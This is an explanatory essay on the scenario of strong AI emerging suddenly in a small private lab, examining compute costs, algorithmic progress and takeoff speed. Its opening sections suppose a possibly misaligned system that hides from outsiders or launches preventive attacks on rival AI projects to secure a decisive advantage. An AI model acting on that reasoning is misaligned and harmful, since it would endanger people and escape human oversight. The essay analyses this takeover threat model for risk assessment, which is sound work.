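# Sudden emergence of strong AI in a small private setting: how to assess the threat

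## The scenario and the questions that test it

The sudden emergence of strong AI in a small private setting is a threat scenario from the AI safety literature. Within days or weeks, a small laboratory, or one person working alone, produces an AI system far stronger than anything known. Governments and the large AI companies get no warning, because they had no reason to watch the people who built it. The new system then faces a strategic problem, because another group may soon make the same discovery and build an equally strong system that could threaten its goals. The first system might attack its possible rivals, hide from them, wait, or look for somebody to bargain with, and people outside would learn of its choice late or not at all.

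Strong AI means an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work, including work outside its training. Many writers use artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean roughly the same thing. Burdette and Demelash, for example, use AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to mean a system that can match or exceed humans. Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in essentially every field, which is close to Brundage's (2015) definition in a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, and by extension the chips that do the calculating. A small private setting is a project with one to a few dozen people, modest compute, and no outside party who knows what it has.

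### A laboratory of twelve

Suppose twelve people run a laboratory on 64 rented AI chips. They are working on a learning method fundamentally different from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents. For a long time the method produces nothing anyone would pay for. Then they make a change that works, and within a month the system passes expert level in one field after another. They tell nobody, and the company that rents them the chips sees only a small customer whose bill has not changed.

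Even the members of this laboratory would not know whether another group was a week or a decade behind them. They might also not know whether the system was misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its developers or humanity want. The example leaves this open, though many versions of the scenario assume misalignment, because a system that faithfully served twelve people with ambitions of their own would also face rivals. An outside assessor knows even less, and has to decide how seriously to take such laboratories without knowing whether one exists.

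Much of the worry concerns a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all opposition if it chose to. The holder could be the AI system or the people who control it. The advantage is relative to everyone else, so even superintelligence does not guarantee it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists nuclear weapons among the reasons to doubt that superintelligence would bring such an advantage. An early superintelligence might find it very hard to neutralise a rival's arsenal before the rival noticed and intervened, partly because the rival can cut its command systems off from outside networks.

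### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of the scenario comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He held that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and that machines would design all the later ones. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the first ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could, and that machine could do the same again. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, so that each gain speeds the next.

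Good thought it more likely than not that all this would happen within the twentieth century. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Shorter quotations tend to drop this condition, but the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept it when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

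Good's reasoning does not depend on who builds the first machine or how many people it takes. His phrase is now commonly used about the largest developers. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) applied it in August to the prospect, described by leading AI figures, of machines beginning to accelerate their own development. The article also quoted Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, as placing the world in the "foothills of the singularity".

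The idea that a small group might build strong AI came later. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short position paper from the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that required new insight, and that faster hardware alone would not solve it. They added that by the time somebody wrote the right software, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies at high speed. If the main obstacle is a lack of insight, a handful of people might overcome it.

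Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the fullest picture of the scenario in his exchanges with the economist Robin Hanson, which began on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and continued on stage at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. In the transcript, *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, each man describes the scenario before arguing about it. In Yudkowsky's telling, a programming team much like the AI teams of the day gains some deep new insights, adds them to what others have published, and goes down into its basement to work. It comes out with an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion follows. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had taken from someone else. Hanson's description of the same events emphasized that something very small becomes very big very quickly, outcompeting the entire rest of the world as it grows.

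The motion they debated was narrower than the scenario. According to Hanson's report, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), they debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in farming and industry had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with 20 fewer votes cast. The vote settles very little, but a concession in Hanson's opening remarks is more informative. He thought the chance of the basement scenario was small, but large enough that somebody ought to be working on it.

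### Three versions of the small group

People who discuss the scenario often have different groups in mind, and evidence about one group may have no bearing on another.

In the version Yudkowsky described, a small group finds a new paradigm, which today means a learning method fundamentally different from that of LLMs. The group's advantage is this idea, so its compute can be modest as long as the method uses it well. The laboratory of twelve is an example of this version, which the researcher Steven Byrnes argues for in *Foom & Doom 1*.

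A small group could also build strong AI by using existing AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, to do the work of a large organisation. The research would still take as much labour, but the agents would supply it, and the group would need no great insight of its own. Byrnes attributes the underlying idea to researchers who expect LLMs to lead to strong AI. They think AI systems will take over the work that people now do to develop AI and adapt it to new uses. The group would depend on a model that somebody else built and would have to pay for the compute to run many copies. Other groups could obtain the same agents. A group could also combine the two routes by having agents look for the new paradigm. Byrnes doubts that LLM agents will discover it, though he accepts that they will help.

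The remaining version concerns a small circle inside a large company or state agency that holds a system nobody outside knows about. Readers of Hanson's 2011 report already distinguished this case from the basement one. One commenter cited the US National Security Agency as proof that a secretive organisation can get ahead and stay ahead if it is big and rich enough. Another pointed out that Hanson's arguments did not apply to states, which start with a large share of the world's research resources and are better at keeping secrets. Strictly, this version falls outside the small private setting, because the compute is not modest. It gets confused with the other two because all three look alike from outside, with nothing visible until a system appears that is far beyond anything known. An investigator would nevertheless look in different places, such as a large company's thousands of employees,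 data centres and dealings with regulators, or the rental agreement of the laboratory of twelve.

### Sudden emergence and what comes after it

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. Writers often call a takeoff "hard" or "fast" without saying which of two separate events they mean. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the two events.

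Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, used "sudden emergence" to mean an abrupt arrival at strong AI after a period in which AI systems mattered little. An "explosive aftermath" is a rapid rise from there to far greater capability. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes sudden emergence as a discontinuity to AGI and the aftermath as a discontinuity from it. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel said the arrival would take perhaps a day or a month. He complained that classic presentations of AI risk discussed the aftermath at length but took the sudden arrival for granted.

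Sudden emergence and an intelligence explosion can each happen without the other. The laboratory's system might emerge suddenly, passing expert level in a month, but then stop improving for years because it has only 64 chips. Large companies might instead approach strong AI gradually, through a long series of useful and widely sold systems, and the last of these might then improve itself far beyond its original ability within weeks. The intelligence explosion in the Axios article is closer to this second case.

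Speed is a separate question from continuity, because a continuous takeoff can still be too fast for anyone to react to. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's account of continuous progress, in which merely very powerful AI comes before incredibly powerful AI. Christiano expects years between them, but the essay adds that the gap could be short and the progress still continuous, as long as there are no sudden jumps.

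Garfinkel's definition needs one adjustment for 2026, because he described a world that AI systems had not changed very much, and they now have. Sudden emergence now has to refer to a particular line of work, meaning that the laboratory's method had produced nothing of consequence before the month in which it produced strong AI. What counts as a jump also depends on the observer. The twelve could have watched thirty daily versions, each a little better than the last, while everyone else saw no intermediate version.

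### Pre-emption and prevention

The new system might attack rivals pre-emptively or preventively. A pre-emptive attack targets a rival believed to be about to attack. A preventive attack targets a rival that is not yet dangerous, or does not yet exist, because it may become dangerous later. Royal Australian Air Force guidance makes the same distinction, describing a pre-emptive strike as a response to an obvious threat of attack and a preventive strike as a way to keep an adversary from acquiring the means to attack.

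Most discussion of pre-emption and AI is actually about prevention. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* considers a "preemptive strike" between the United States and China while both are still racing towards AGI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* uses "preemptive attack" for a strike on a rival state's unfinished project. It discusses "mutually assured AI malfunction", a proposal under which states would sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through AI. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's (2025) RAND commentary on that proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, concerns what its summary more accurately calls "preventive sabotage". Burdette and Demelash also use the right word when they ask whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states into war. The same mistake is easy to make about AI systems that attack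 each other. A. Nobody, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an AGI that eliminates a rival before it can become a threat, which is prevention by definition.

The distinction affects what the attacker has to know. If the laboratory's system found another AI system already breaking into its machines and struck back, it would be acting on evidence of an attack under way or about to begin. If it instead wrecked a university group's half-finished training run, it would be acting on a forecast that the group would succeed, that the group's system would be hostile, and that waiting would make matters worse. Each part of that forecast could be wrong. A preventive attack could also hit people who did not know they were anyone's rivals.

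### The order of the questions

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky asked Hanson to separate the question of whether an AI with such potential could exist from the question of whether a single group would hold it. Assessing the whole scenario requires more specific questions. Their order matters because the answer to one often determines whether the next is worth asking.

1. Could a small group afford to build strong AI? If it could not, the later questions arise only for large developers.
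2. Would the jump in ability be sudden? If strong AI took years to arrive, outsiders would see weaker versions first, and other developers would probably have comparable systems by the end.
3. How soon would a second system follow? The interval between the first strong AI system and the second is the lead time. If a rival is years away, there is little reason to hurry.
4. Would the new system see possible rivals as a threat? That depends on its goals and on what a rival could do to them.
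5. If it did, would it do better to strike now or to wait? An early attack meets weaker rivals, but it also gives the attacker away.
6. Would a bargain serve it better than an attack? This requires somebody to bargain with, and some ground for believing that both sides will keep the bargain.
7. What could governments and other developers see, and what could they do about it?

Experiments on today's AI systems give some evidence about how a strong AI might choose between attack, delay and agreement, but they cannot show whether twelve people could build one in secret.

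Suddenness has the widest effect on the scenario's other assumptions. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* observes that a decisive strategic advantage and a single critical moment of deployment both arguably require a large discontinuity, so the value of planning for them depends on how likely a discontinuity is. The value of ordinary precautions also depends on how suddenly strong AI emerges. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that a slow takeoff would let people test AIs slightly below human level and bring governments in before the stakes were highest. A fast takeoff would give them little warning.

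The chain can also be written as a product of probabilities. Suppose an assessor gives one chance in ten that a small group could build strong AI within some period. If it did, the assessor gives a one-half chance of a sudden arrival, a one-half chance of a rival close enough to matter, and a one-in-five chance that the system would then attack. The product is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.005, or one in two hundred. These numbers are arbitrary, and the calculation is easy to misuse. Each probability after the first must assume that the earlier steps have happened, which can change it a great deal. For example, if twelve people can afford a method, another twelve may be able to afford it too. The product also covers only one way a disaster could happen. An assessor who rules out a small group at the first question still has to ask the remaining questions about the large company with a secret.

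## Could a small group afford to build strong AI?

Building strong AI takes compute, data, people and time. Researchers know fairly well how much of each a large language model needs. They disagree about whether a different method would need nearly as much, and whether the laboratory of twelve could build strong AI depends on the answer.

### 64 chips against the frontier

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. The largest run of known size produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some later runs are probably larger, since the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars,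 roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, supply the numbers for a comparison. They take the peak speed of an H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 training chip, as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. They assume that ordinary training reaches 15 to 35 per cent of that peak, and that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. Suppose the laboratory rents 64 such chips and gets the full 35 per cent. In a 30-day month, or about 2.59 million seconds, it performs

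64 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 × (2.59 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.7 × 10²² operations

for a rent of roughly $70,000 to $140,000. At that rate the Grok 4 run would take about 8,700 months, or 725 years. Chips five times as fast would still need 145 years.

The gap is wider when all of a developer's chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 27,000 times the laboratory's supply. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in the comparison, had about 615,000. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

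A group of this size cannot build strong AI by training its own frontier language model. It needs either a method that uses thousands of times less compute or a model that somebody else has trained.

### The brain as an existence proof

Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that such a method exists, because the human brain uses one. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into a rather small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans invented farming, science and computers without any change to their brain design. Byrnes thinks most of this ability comes from the cortex, which he describes as more or less a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack and nobody has yet found.

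He guesses that something like one consumer gaming chip would be enough both to train an AI with human ability from scratch and to run it at human speed. He also says that the new paradigm would need a thousandth of the training compute that LLMs used in 2022. His benchmark is GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so his claim implies 2 × 10²² operations. The laboratory's 64 chips could do that in under eleven days.

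Byrnes estimates that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, starting from when the new paradigm still seems irrelevant. He reads *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLM-based systems take over AI research, as needing millions of person-years to cross the same gap. The estimates differ so much because they assume different kinds of work. If AI systems lack the core of intelligence, somebody has to do research and development for each new field they enter. A system that has the core would learn industrial design or robotics for itself, as people do. Twelve people could do 30 person-years of work in two and a half years, but they would need more than 80,000 years to do a million.

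However, the low figure covers only the last part of the work. Byrnes thinks most of the work is getting a new paradigm to do anything relevant, and that the rest goes quickly. He also points out that decades of research and billions of dollars have not produced a correct theory of the cortex. A small group would have to do the earlier work itself or find most of it in published research.

Readers also disputed that a simple core means a small effort would be enough. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that LLMs have a simple core too. He thought a 30-page guide could convey it, but reaching today's LLMs had still taken many years of research. Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on twenty separate innovations, each hard to find, and noted that the genome has room for them. A third doubted that anything was missing. He cited the neuroscientist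 Beren Millidge, who holds that machine learning researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter added that several alternatives to the Transformer, the design behind most LLMs, match it without substantially beating it. On that view, they share a bottleneck and most of the gains come from scale.

The brain shows that a compact learning system can reach human ability, but it is much weaker evidence about how much people would have to spend to find the algorithm.

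### From synapses to operations

Byrnes bases his compute figure on his opinions about which computations the brain performs and how, which he defends in a separate essay. The usual method is to count synapses, the connections between neurons, and the signals they carry. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. If each carries about one signal a second, and each signal takes one to ten operations, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. The peak speed of one H800 is at the top of that range, and that of a good gaming chip is near the bottom.

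Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so by this estimate a person's brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations while they grow up and become an expert. One commenter on Byrnes's essay used 3 × 10²³ for a human lifetime, put the price of that much compute at about $200,000, and expected it to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

Byrnes himself expects researchers to need even less computation, training such a system in a couple of weeks on something like ten H100s. At 35 per cent of peak speed, that is about 4 × 10²¹ operations, some seventy times fewer than the commenter's figure for a human lifetime. Byrnes assumes that training can go at least a hundred times faster than a human upbringing because of faster processing, parallel copies and the removal of human inefficiencies. But faster processing and parallel copies only get the same operations done sooner. The total would fall only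 if most of what a brain does in thirty years were unnecessary for learning, which may be true but can't be established by counting synapses.

The count has other weak points:

- **Operations per signal.** Nobody knows how much of a synapse's chemistry matters to the algorithm. If a signal is worth a thousand operations, the estimate rises a thousandfold. An algorithm that gets the same result without imitating synapses at all could be far cheaper.
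- **Memory traffic.** Chips are good at arithmetic and much slower at fetching scattered data, which is roughly what a network of synapses requires. One commenter gave a figure of 5,000 modern chips to match the brain on this measure. The number came from a chatbot, and he had not checked it. It also assumes that the AI copies the brain's wiring, though the objection holds for any algorithm with similar traffic.
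- **Evolution.** A newborn brain already contains the results of a very long search. Another commenter asked why the estimate should sit near one lifetime when it could sit closer to the compute of evolution. The small genome limits how much evolution could store, but it does not limit how much searching evolution did to find it.
- **The first version.** An early version of an algorithm is rarely an efficient one. Greenblatt expected the first systems of a new paradigm to need about a thousand times more compute than a human lifetime to match top experts.

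The last point makes the most difference to a small group, as the laboratory's chips show:

| Training run | Operations | Time on 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: ten H100s for two weeks | 4 × 10²¹ | 2 days |
| Byrnes: a thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | 10 days |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 29 years |
| Greenblatt: a thousand lifetimes | 3 × 10²⁶ | 435 years |
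| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 725 years |

If Greenblatt is right, the first strong AI that works will need a frontier-sized training run. He expected somebody with a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Byrnes answers that researchers would make the algorithm efficient early, while it still seemed irrelevant, because nobody spends a year on a training run that a few months of engineering would shorten.

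Greenblatt's prediction also requires the owner of the large cluster to have the idea, but in this case only the twelve have it. They might still fail, because a crude first version might do nothing interesting on 64 chips, and they would then probably drop the method.

### The cost of finding out what works

A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that, even with cheap algorithms, a learning system has to find out whether its attempts succeed. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, could do this entirely inside a computer because the rules of the game determine who won. A system that learns to run a company or develop a drug has to wait to see how customers or cell cultures respond. That takes resources from the start, and the reader doubted that anyone could do it covertly.

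Byrnes replied that strong AI is the ability to work things out, and that a system need not know everything beforehand. It could start with no knowledge of cryptocurrency, spend a day reading and trying out code, and end up better than a world expert. The reply works for subjects whose answers can be found through text, code and simulation, but less well for experimental biology. If the twelve say that their system passed expert level in many fields within a month, an assessor should ask how they know. A computer can check the work in mathematics and programming, but in chemistry they have probably tested the system only on questions whose answers were already published.

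The developers also have to test their own ideas, and at the large companies this costs more than the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with less than 10 per cent going to the final runs of released models. Over roughly a year, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million respectively, with final runs taking about 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

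If final runs also took a tenth of the laboratory's compute, the project would need 2 × 10²³ operations in total rather than Byrnes's 2 × 10²², which would take three and a half months on 64 chips. With a final run the size of a human lifetime, the project would take more than four years. Three LLM companies are a poor guide to a new paradigm, though, and if a method needs little compute for a full run, its experiments need little too. A group that can train a system in ten days can try about 35 full-sized variants in a year, which no frontier developer can do with its largest models.

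### How fast the bill falls

The compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The paper analysed more than 200 model evaluations and gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of around 2 to 22 months for the halving time. Getting from the Grok 4 run down to one month of the laboratory's compute takes 13 halvings. At eight months each, the laboratory would have to wait almost nine years, with a range of about two to 24 years across the confidence interval.

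This extrapolation assumes that the improvements help a small user as much as a large one, but most apparently do not. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested key innovations from the same period by removing them from small models and measuring the loss. These experiments could account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency at small scale, whereas earlier work had estimated the total gain at 22,000-fold. A summary from the same team, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the past decade's gains to innovations whose benefit grows with compute.

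The main example is the switch around 2018 from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) explains the effect with invented numbers. Suppose Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. The usual method would then show a further tenfold improvement between those years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

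Excluding such effects, Byrnes estimates that the learning algorithm itself has probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, beyond the Transformer with well-chosen settings. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better training data and to engineering for particular hardware. Gains from that engineering are limited, because nobody can use more than 100 per cent of a chip's capacity. He also suspects that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, counted some gains twice when he guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

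Byrnes says that he is no expert and has never trained an LLM, but a later experiment supports his view. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year. They trained the combinations using up to 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny amount of compute, and tested them on fairly easy questions. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient.

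This mostly works against a small group that trains language models. The group can download the better data, but it operates at too small a scale to benefit from the most valuable innovations. DeepSeek-V3, a model well known for its efficient training, needed 2.8 million chip-hours for its final run, against 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at large scale. Even DeepSeek-V3's final run would take five years on the laboratory's chips.

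*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the AI company Magic, reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a much newer model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of about $0.5 million. That is roughly half the compute GPT-3 took, and the laboratory could do it in under three months. But the comparison covers only how well the models predict text, before the further training that makes a useful agent. The $0.5 million also excludes the work of developing the training method.

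Byrnes takes the record with LLMs as a sign that people who know what they want a learning algorithm to do soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. If so, a group with a new paradigm would not have a long series of improvements ahead of it, and its first working version might already be cheap. He does not consider the analogy with LLMs very strong evidence.

The Transformer's advantage over its predecessor was smaller at small scale. If the twelve found a new method of that type, it might look unremarkable on 64 chips, and only somebody with a hundred times as many would see its strength. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this pattern as weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor basis for predicting future ones.

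### One researcher and many agents

AI agents can also reduce the number of people a small group needs. In October 2026 Mirendil, a start-up in San Francisco, reported that one researcher had trained a large language model from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million. DoNews' *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) summarises the company's own account, *Pretraining at scale without a pretraining team*. The researcher chose what to try, decided which results to trust and stepped in when necessary. AI agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the code, ran the experiments and traced faults. The project started with no existing training code except general-purpose libraries, and used only public data, with no synthetic data or distillation from other models.

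The result, Mirendil-Base, has between 100 and 500 billion parameters and specialises in code. The company tested how well the model predicted code from repositories new to it, using an error score on which lower is better. Mirendil-Base scored 0.222, which was worse than the 0.193 scored by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but better than the scores of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.

The score makes Mirendil-Base look closer to the frontier than it is. DoNews points out that the score normally worsens when a base model is trained further to become a usable assistant. Kimi K3 had been through that training, but Mirendil-Base had not. Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put that gap at six to seven months in cyber capabilities. So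 in the one field it was built for, Mirendil-Base trails a model that is itself behind the frontier. Two larger versions are still in training. The company does not describe its process as fully autonomous self-improvement.

Mirendil also has far more resources than a group working in a basement. It has about 20 staff, drawn from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) puts its announced funding at $1.2 billion. The $10 million would pay the laboratory's chip rent for six to twelve years. The agents replaced a large team of specialists, but Mirendil itself says that the bottleneck has moved to compute, data and the judgement of the person in charge. Of these, the twelve are shortest of compute.

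How much agents speed up research in general is uncertain. In July METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, cited self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold from Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model and about twofold from a study of its own. Anthropic and METR both urge great caution about these figures. With a fourfold gain, the twelve would do the work of 48 people and complete Byrnes's 30 person-years in under eight months. A million person-years would still take them about 20,000 years. They could shorten that by running more agents, but every agent needs compute.

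The clearest direct tests concern small, well-defined problems. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s, and METR (2026) noted in April that AI agents had earned credit for four recent contributions. In May the company Prime Intellect let two agents work for two weeks on a version scored by the number of training steps. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that they used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours to cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2 per cent improvement on a method that already worked. The laboratory's chips could supply that many hours in nine days.

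Byrnes argues that a long and fruitless search for an idea does not show that the idea is complicated, since many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. Even if a new learning paradigm is simple, however, it is unclear whether agents on a small budget could find it. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but the only sure way to check a learning algorithm is to train something with it.

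### Open weights and distillation

A small group can afford AI agents because of what others have already spent. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own chips also gains privacy, because no supplier can watch its work.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes the model reproducing a known set of relations in astrophysics in about two hours, work that would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. The model cross-checked more than 20 papers, built the numerical software and found inconsistencies in published formulas. The twelve could have such an assistant today, though not in great numbers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. Sixty-four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold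 three copies, and each copy can serve many agents at once, but running all three would leave almost no capacity for experiments.

Publishing a model's weights and recipe does not give other people the means to build the next model. In *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation*, a programmer has rewritten Kimi K3's published design as working code. The code can describe the full model or run a 20-million-parameter version on a laptop, but it does not cover training on a large cluster.

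Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives a small group some of the benefit of a large training run without having to do one. According to an Anthropic disclosure cited by Denain and Wu, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models. MiniMax still spent $141 million on research compute in a year, roughly 85 to 170 times the laboratory's annual rent. Distillation works best for abilities that the stronger model already has. It can bring a group close to the frontier, and good agents may then help with the search for something new, but distillation alone will not produce a system far stronger than all existing models.

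### Cheap imitation and cheap discovery

Repeating a known result can become very cheap. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, a public training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold drop could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. One person can go well beyond GPT-2 for somewhat more money. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes how Vergnes did this in his evenings. The final run took 43 hours on eight rented chips.

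The fall may be even steeper at the frontier. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match a known capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which are easy to match with less compute because their developers used a great deal of it to make up for inefficient methods.

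These are the prices of reproducing what others have already discovered. Nobody could have trained nanochat for $73 in 2019, because the chips, the data and many of the techniques did not exist, and other people later paid to develop them. An imitator also knows that the goal is achievable and roughly how to reach it, while a discoverer has to pay for failed attempts without knowing whether the next one will succeed. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence once somebody has found and developed the new paradigm. That estimate applies to imitators, and the first group to succeed could have to spend much more.

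A large training run with today's methods costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a method that nobody has tried could cost less. It is therefore also a mistake to treat the frontier companies' spending as the least that anyone could spend.

An assessor must also decide whether to estimate the chances of one particular group or the chances that any group succeeds. A particular group of twelve might have one chance in ten thousand of finding a cheap method. If a thousand such groups were trying, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be nearly one in ten. Their chances are not independent, however, because all of them will fail if no method works on so small a budget. The assessor should therefore first estimate how likely it is that a cheap method exists, and then how likely it is that somebody finds it if it does.

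## Would the jump in ability be sudden?

A cheap method for building strong AI might still produce it slowly. A system could take years to go from useless to expert, and its makers would probably have to publish, sell something or raise money along the way. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about speed, and much of the later argument about it develops a point that one of them had made.

### The tool company and the self-rewriting machine

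The blog exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) opened with an imaginary company that Hanson called UberTool. Its tools help improve one another, so it spends millions improving the whole set and keeps the results to itself. It goes public with them only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that tools have always helped improve other tools, but that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

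The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build a set of computer tools that would rapidly improve each other. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the most powerful technology of his century years before almost anyone else, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

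Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart had lacked "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further progress. A better text editor saves an engineer some time but leaves the engineer's brain the same, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code improves the thing that does the rewriting. Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull away from everything else within weeks or hours, and then quickly produce technology that would take people decades. He saw a precedent in the human brain, which is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms.

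Hanson also wrote that one competitor can outrun the rest more easily when quality depends on a few crucial choices, early wins bring resources for later ones, and little information leaks out. Outrunning them is harder when firms buy their inputs from each other, because the suppliers share in the winner's gains. Hanson observed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, whereas the gains from farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily than it once did. Yudkowsky agreed and added other conditions. For example, competitors with very different designs will differ more in performance, and an AI that takes over poorly defended computers may be able to keep other AIs off them.

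The laboratory of twelve meets several of these conditions. Its success depends on one change to a method that nobody else uses, and it has told no one. But it has few resources, and it rents its chips from a company that can raise the price or end the contract.

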